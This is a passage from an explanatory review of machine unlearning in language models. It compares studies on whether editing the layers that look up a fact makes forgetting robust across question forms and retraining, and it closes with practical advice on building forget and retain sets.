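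Wang and Veitch (2025) report a more extreme case in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, which they chose using probes. A simple edit worked much better on these heads than on random ones, but when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads were often just as good. They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for 5 of them the edit was as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. A researcher who had tried only the chosen heads would have thought the evidence for them was excellent. Truthfulness isn't a single fact, though, so the numbers may not carry over to single facts.

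A fair test therefore needs an equally well-trained change elsewhere in the model. If both changes work on the trained query form, the test should compare their effects on forms that neither was trained on.

### Changing the lookup instead of the output

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes roughly this comparison in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. It separates *fact lookup*, which adds information such as "basketball" to the vector at an athlete's name, from *attribute extraction*, which turns that information into an answer. These are two of the steps that Geva and colleagues described. Methods such as causal tracing rank components by their effect on the output. Guo and colleagues suspected that this ranking favours extraction, and that changing extraction would leave the fact available to other query forms.

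They used two sets of facts and had to find the lookup differently in each:

- **Athletes.** For 1,567 athletes who play baseball, basketball or football, they trained probes to read the sport from the vectors after each layer. Accuracy rose steeply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other models, so they took the feed-forward layers there as the lookup.
- **Varied facts.** The facts in CounterFact, a collection that Meng and colleagues built, have too many possible answers for such probes. Here they used *path patching*, which changes the activity along one connection at a time. They looked for components that affect the answer directly, which they counted as extraction, and then for feed-forward layers that affect it by way of those components.

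They then fine-tuned only the chosen parts on the prompt "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of", while also training to preserve other facts and ordinary text. The sets chosen by lookup, by tracing and at random had the same number of parameters. The table shows accuracy after unlearning the sport of every basketball player.

| Parts trained | Trained prompt | Multiple choice | Other athletes | General knowledge (MMLU) |
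|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching, a faster kind of tracing | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Changing the parts selected by attribution patching led to clear form-dependent bias: the model forgot perfectly on the trained prompt but still scored 76.7% in multiple choice. Changing the lookup avoided this, and training the whole model nearly did too. Choosing the lookup therefore helps mainly in comparison with choosing the wrong parts.

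The 11% is also suspiciously low, since guessing among the four options would give 25%. The model seems to have learned to avoid "basketball". The facts it had to keep were all about other sports, so a model that always avoided that answer would have passed every test in the table.

Changing the sports of individual athletes avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 16 or 64 athletes one of the two wrong sports, so no rule about a single sport could produce the right results. With every method, the models learned the new answers on the trained prompt. Only the lookup edits carried over usefully to multiple choice, where models with these edits chose the new sport over 40 points more often than models edited using the other localization methods. On CounterFact, lookup edits also transferred best to multiple choice and changed similar facts slightly less.

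I find this the most persuasive evidence that sentence completion and multiple choice share a component. General damage could make a model get Stephen King's birth year wrong, but it wouldn't make the model pick the specific wrong year that researchers had taught it using another query form. Both routes must be able to use what training writes in those layers. This still doesn't prove that the old fact was stored only there, because the new one could outweigh copies elsewhere. If multiple choice had its own copy in later layers, that copy was too weak to override the new fact.

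#### Relearning and probes

Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the real sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. As much as 63% of the forgotten information came back when causal tracing had chosen where to edit, compared with about 20% for the lookup edits. The appendix makes this contrast less impressive, because editing the whole model, all the feed-forward layers or random parts gave results close to those of the lookup edits. On CounterFact, no more than 7% came back with any method, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

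Next they trained probes on athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied them to the edited athletes. After the tracing-based edits, probes in early layers could still read the original sport almost perfectly. After the lookup edits, probes read the original sport least often and picked up the new one in earlier layers. This partly follows from the design, since a change to late layers can't affect activity in earlier ones, and in Gemma-7B the tracing methods mainly chose late layers. The finding still helps explain the multiple-choice results, because a sport that a probe can read at layer 8 is also available to any route that uses it.

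The size of the edits doesn't seem to explain the advantage either. When Guo and colleagues switched off weights instead of retraining them, targeting the lookup still generally made forgetting more robust for the same number of weights.

### When the exact parameters don't matter

Lee and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since unlearning worked about equally well whether or not they changed the value vectors in which the model had learned about the invented authors.

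They had started with three published methods for locating knowledge. For each method, they applied negative preference optimization only to the top 10% of value vectors, then scored how well the model forgot the targets while keeping its other knowledge. Random vectors scored better than the located vectors from all three methods, with 0.529 compared with 0.491 to 0.525 in Llama 3.1, and 0.582 compared with 0.508 to 0.542 in OLMo 2 (higher is better).

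Those methods might have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues chose the storage location themselves. Even with the right vectors known, none of 16 comparisons came close to a significant difference (every p-value was above 0.3). The researchers also tried training the model more directly, ignoring its answers and making each feed-forward layer reproduce the outputs of a model that had never learned about the authors. Changing the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones.

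The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they compared different kinds of location. Lee and colleagues scattered both sets of vectors at random across the model, so the sets had roughly the same mix of early and late layers, whereas Guo and colleagues compared components at different depths. It may well be that depth matters and the exact vectors at a given depth don't. Later layers receive only the sum of a layer's value vectors, so one vector can cancel what another in the same layer adds.

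The two studies also measured different things. Lee and colleagues measured the balance between forgetting and retention but did not test multiple choice or retraining. In Guo and colleagues' editing experiments, the methods also did almost equally well on the trained prompt, and the differences appeared when the query form changed. The models in Lee and colleagues' study learned about fictional authors in fine-tuning, while those in Guo and colleagues' study learned the athletes' sports in pretraining. Lee and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for models whose training updated all the parameters.

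Researchers could test this explanation by repeating Lee and colleagues' experiment with facts stored only in early or only in late layers. They would change the right vectors, other vectors at the same depth, or vectors at a different depth, and then test every query form. If depth is what matters, changing other vectors at the same depth should work nearly as well as changing the right ones.

### Redirecting the whole subject

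Ye and colleagues intervene even earlier, with the edit that makes a model treat "Stephen King" as "Donald Trump". Their method, ROCR (Rank-One Concept Redirection), resembles ROME, but it replaces the concept a name evokes instead of attaching one new fact to the name. It needs no fine-tuning and worked best in shallow layers. On their benchmark of query forms, they report that it produced more effective forgetting than the training-based methods, whose scores varied widely between questions, fill-in-the-blank prompts and multiple choice.

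Forgetting on every query form would be a practical success, but both explanations predict it. Even if the model had a separate copy of King's birth year for each form, a representation of Trump in the early layers would leave all the copies intact but activate none of them. The result supports a shared representation of the subject, as the entity cells do, but it is weak evidence of how many times the model stores the year.

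Erasing everything about a subject suits the benchmark, which requires the model to forget people completely, but it differs from removing one fact, such as a home address. A question that describes King without naming him could also avoid the edit, at least until the model writes his name.

The scores can also depend on the replacement. Trump was born in 1946, so a model that has fully confused the two men would probably still pick 1947 over 2004, and the test would record a leak. A good test would include an option that is right for the replacement, so that researchers can tell redirection from recall.

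### Storing facts in known parameters

The weakness of all these studies of ordinary models is that nobody knows where the fact was stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) address this by deciding in advance where facts will be stored. They continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and material about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks. Text about a person could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. Three groups then served as the people to forget and the other three as the people to keep.

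To test whether an unlearning method changes the right weights, they rank weights by how much or in what way each one changed. The method's score is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups' share ranks above a random weight from outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They tried several rankings and kept the most favourable one for each method.

They tested AlphaEdit, a method based on ROME and designed to protect other facts; MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose which modules to train; and SimNPO, a simplified version of negative preference optimization. For comparison, they also tested an "oracle" that was given the true location and applied gradient difference only to those weights. The table shows the results for email addresses.

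| Method | Email text still correct, 1B | Localization score, 1B | Email text still correct, 7B | Localization score, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 0.500 | 37.1% | 0.500 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 0.500 | 1.6% | 0.500 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 0.515 | 9.8% | 0.512 | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 0.915 | 1.6% | 0.911 | −1.5 |

In the 7B model, MemFlex and the oracle left the same amount of email text correct, although MemFlex targeted the store no better than chance. This is direct evidence that we can't tell from a model's answers whether training changed the store. The oracle's high targeting score is expected, because it could change only the store.

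Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on personal data about other people, and asked for each of 100 forgotten email addresses up to 200 times. Models that had gone through AlphaEdit or MemFlex gave away a large share of them. SimNPO did better and the oracle best. There were some exceptions:

- For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted retraining as well as the oracle did, despite its poor localization score.
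- MemFlex leaked no phone numbers at all in the 7B model.
- The 7B model leaked much less than the 1B model overall, and Boglioni and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten better or the retraining was too weak.

They conclude that precise changes can lead to more robust forgetting. They may well be right, but the oracle differed from SimNPO in both its training objective and the weights it changed. Lee and colleagues kept the objective the same and found no benefit from targeting the right location, at least before any retraining. The comparison still needs a control that applies gradient difference to an equal number of weights outside the forget groups' share.

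Another concern is that when the models had to forget some people's email addresses, the facts they had to keep were of a different kind, such as other people's phone numbers. Boglioni and colleagues chose different kinds because some methods performed badly when the facts to forget and the facts to keep were of the same kind. But a model that had learned to block every request for an email address would do well on both sets. This may be how some methods forgot so much while hardly changing the store.

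#### What forced storage can't show

LACUNA shows what precise editing could achieve if someone knew where a fact was. It can't show how ordinary models store facts, because the researchers determined where the facts were stored. They point out that storage in ordinary models may not be very localized. Models also memorized the data better when trained without this restriction, and hardly memorized it at all when only 1% or 2% of the weights were allowed per group.

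The oracle's success also doesn't show that a single copy is enough. Each group's 5% of the weights was scattered through nearly all the layers, and every article, forum post and question about a person trained the same 5%. Those weights could hold several copies for different query forms, including copies at different depths like the ones fine-tuning can produce. The oracle changed all those weights together, so it would succeed whether they held one copy or several.

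That is a weakness for anyone who wants to know how models store facts, but an advantage for a developer who wants to delete them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserves some parameters for a chosen subject before training. Text about that subject can't update the rest of the model. On other text, the method switches the reserved parameters off, so the model learns to work without them. After training, it sets them to zero. If this works as intended, it removes every copy of the knowledge at once, so the developer doesn't need to know how many there were.

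Confining knowledge to removable parts of a model is much harder after training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move a trained model's hazardous knowledge into removable components called experts. When the researchers only restricted the gradients, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of that knowledge after the experts were removed, because the original parameters had held it all along. Further steps moved more of it out, but removing the experts still left 30.5 to 36.6 points on the biology part of the test, which the researchers had to remove with a separate cleanup. A developer would then need to find out whether the cleanup erased the remaining knowledge or only blocked it.

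### Choosing a forget set

Most developers who are asked to remove a fact have a finished model to work with. Before unlearning, they should query the model for the fact in every form they care about. A form that doesn't retrieve the fact at this stage isn't necessarily safe, because later training could make it work. In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, the gap between statements and lists widened as a model trained only on statements learned the facts.

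What to put in the forget set then depends on the results of a trial run:

| Result of the trial | Forget set | What else to change |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting reaches untrained forms, and control facts survive | One or two forms with varied wording | Little; keep testing forms left out of training |
| The trained form recovers after retraining on other facts | More forms may only add more blocks | Train the lookup layers or the whole model, and avoid changing only late layers |
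| The trained form stays forgotten, but other forms still work | Every form that leaks, except one kept for testing | Add the last form too if it doesn't improve |
| Other facts about the subject disappear as well | The same forms, with gentler training | Add those other facts to the set to keep |
| The results are mixed or noisy | Several forms from the start | Use more facts and repeat the trial |

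The third row takes the most work, since each new form could need its own examples. Multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions deserve priority because they were more resistant to forgetting in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, while true-or-false and assertion–reason questions showed the most forgetting. The models also lost most of the knowledge they were supposed to keep on fill-in-the-blank questions, so these belong in both sets.

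Tests also need to vary the wording within each form of question. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used three small models to write five rewordings each of every question to be forgotten, and some of these brought back answers that the original question no longer did. It makes sense to count a fact as forgotten only if none of its rewordings brings back the answer. The same paper warns that yes-or-no questions measure forgetting poorly because their answers are easy to guess. Replacing a fact instead of deleting it raises a similar problem. In *ForgetBench* (2026), AlphaEdit kept its new answers well on the original queries over a long series of edits, but did substantially worse on rewordings.

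Nobody can train on every query. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) lists 25 types of rewording, which turned 4,000 questions into 52,916 in English, before translation into 40 languages. Training on a sample of types and languages, with some of each held back for testing, is more realistic. For a routine check, *Cascade* (2026) uses 11 prompts per fact: the original question, a paraphrase, and three each of indirect questions, partial clues and explicit attempts at extraction. If developers can still choose the text that teaches the model a fact, they can also vary its wording, as Wu and colleagues recommend.

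The facts to keep should appear in the same question forms as the facts to forget. Otherwise training can succeed by blocking all questions in one form, about one sport or about one type of personal data. If the fact to forget is Stephen King's birth year, the forget set could ask for it in open, fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions. The retain set would then use all three forms to ask for the titles of his novels and the birth years of other novelists.
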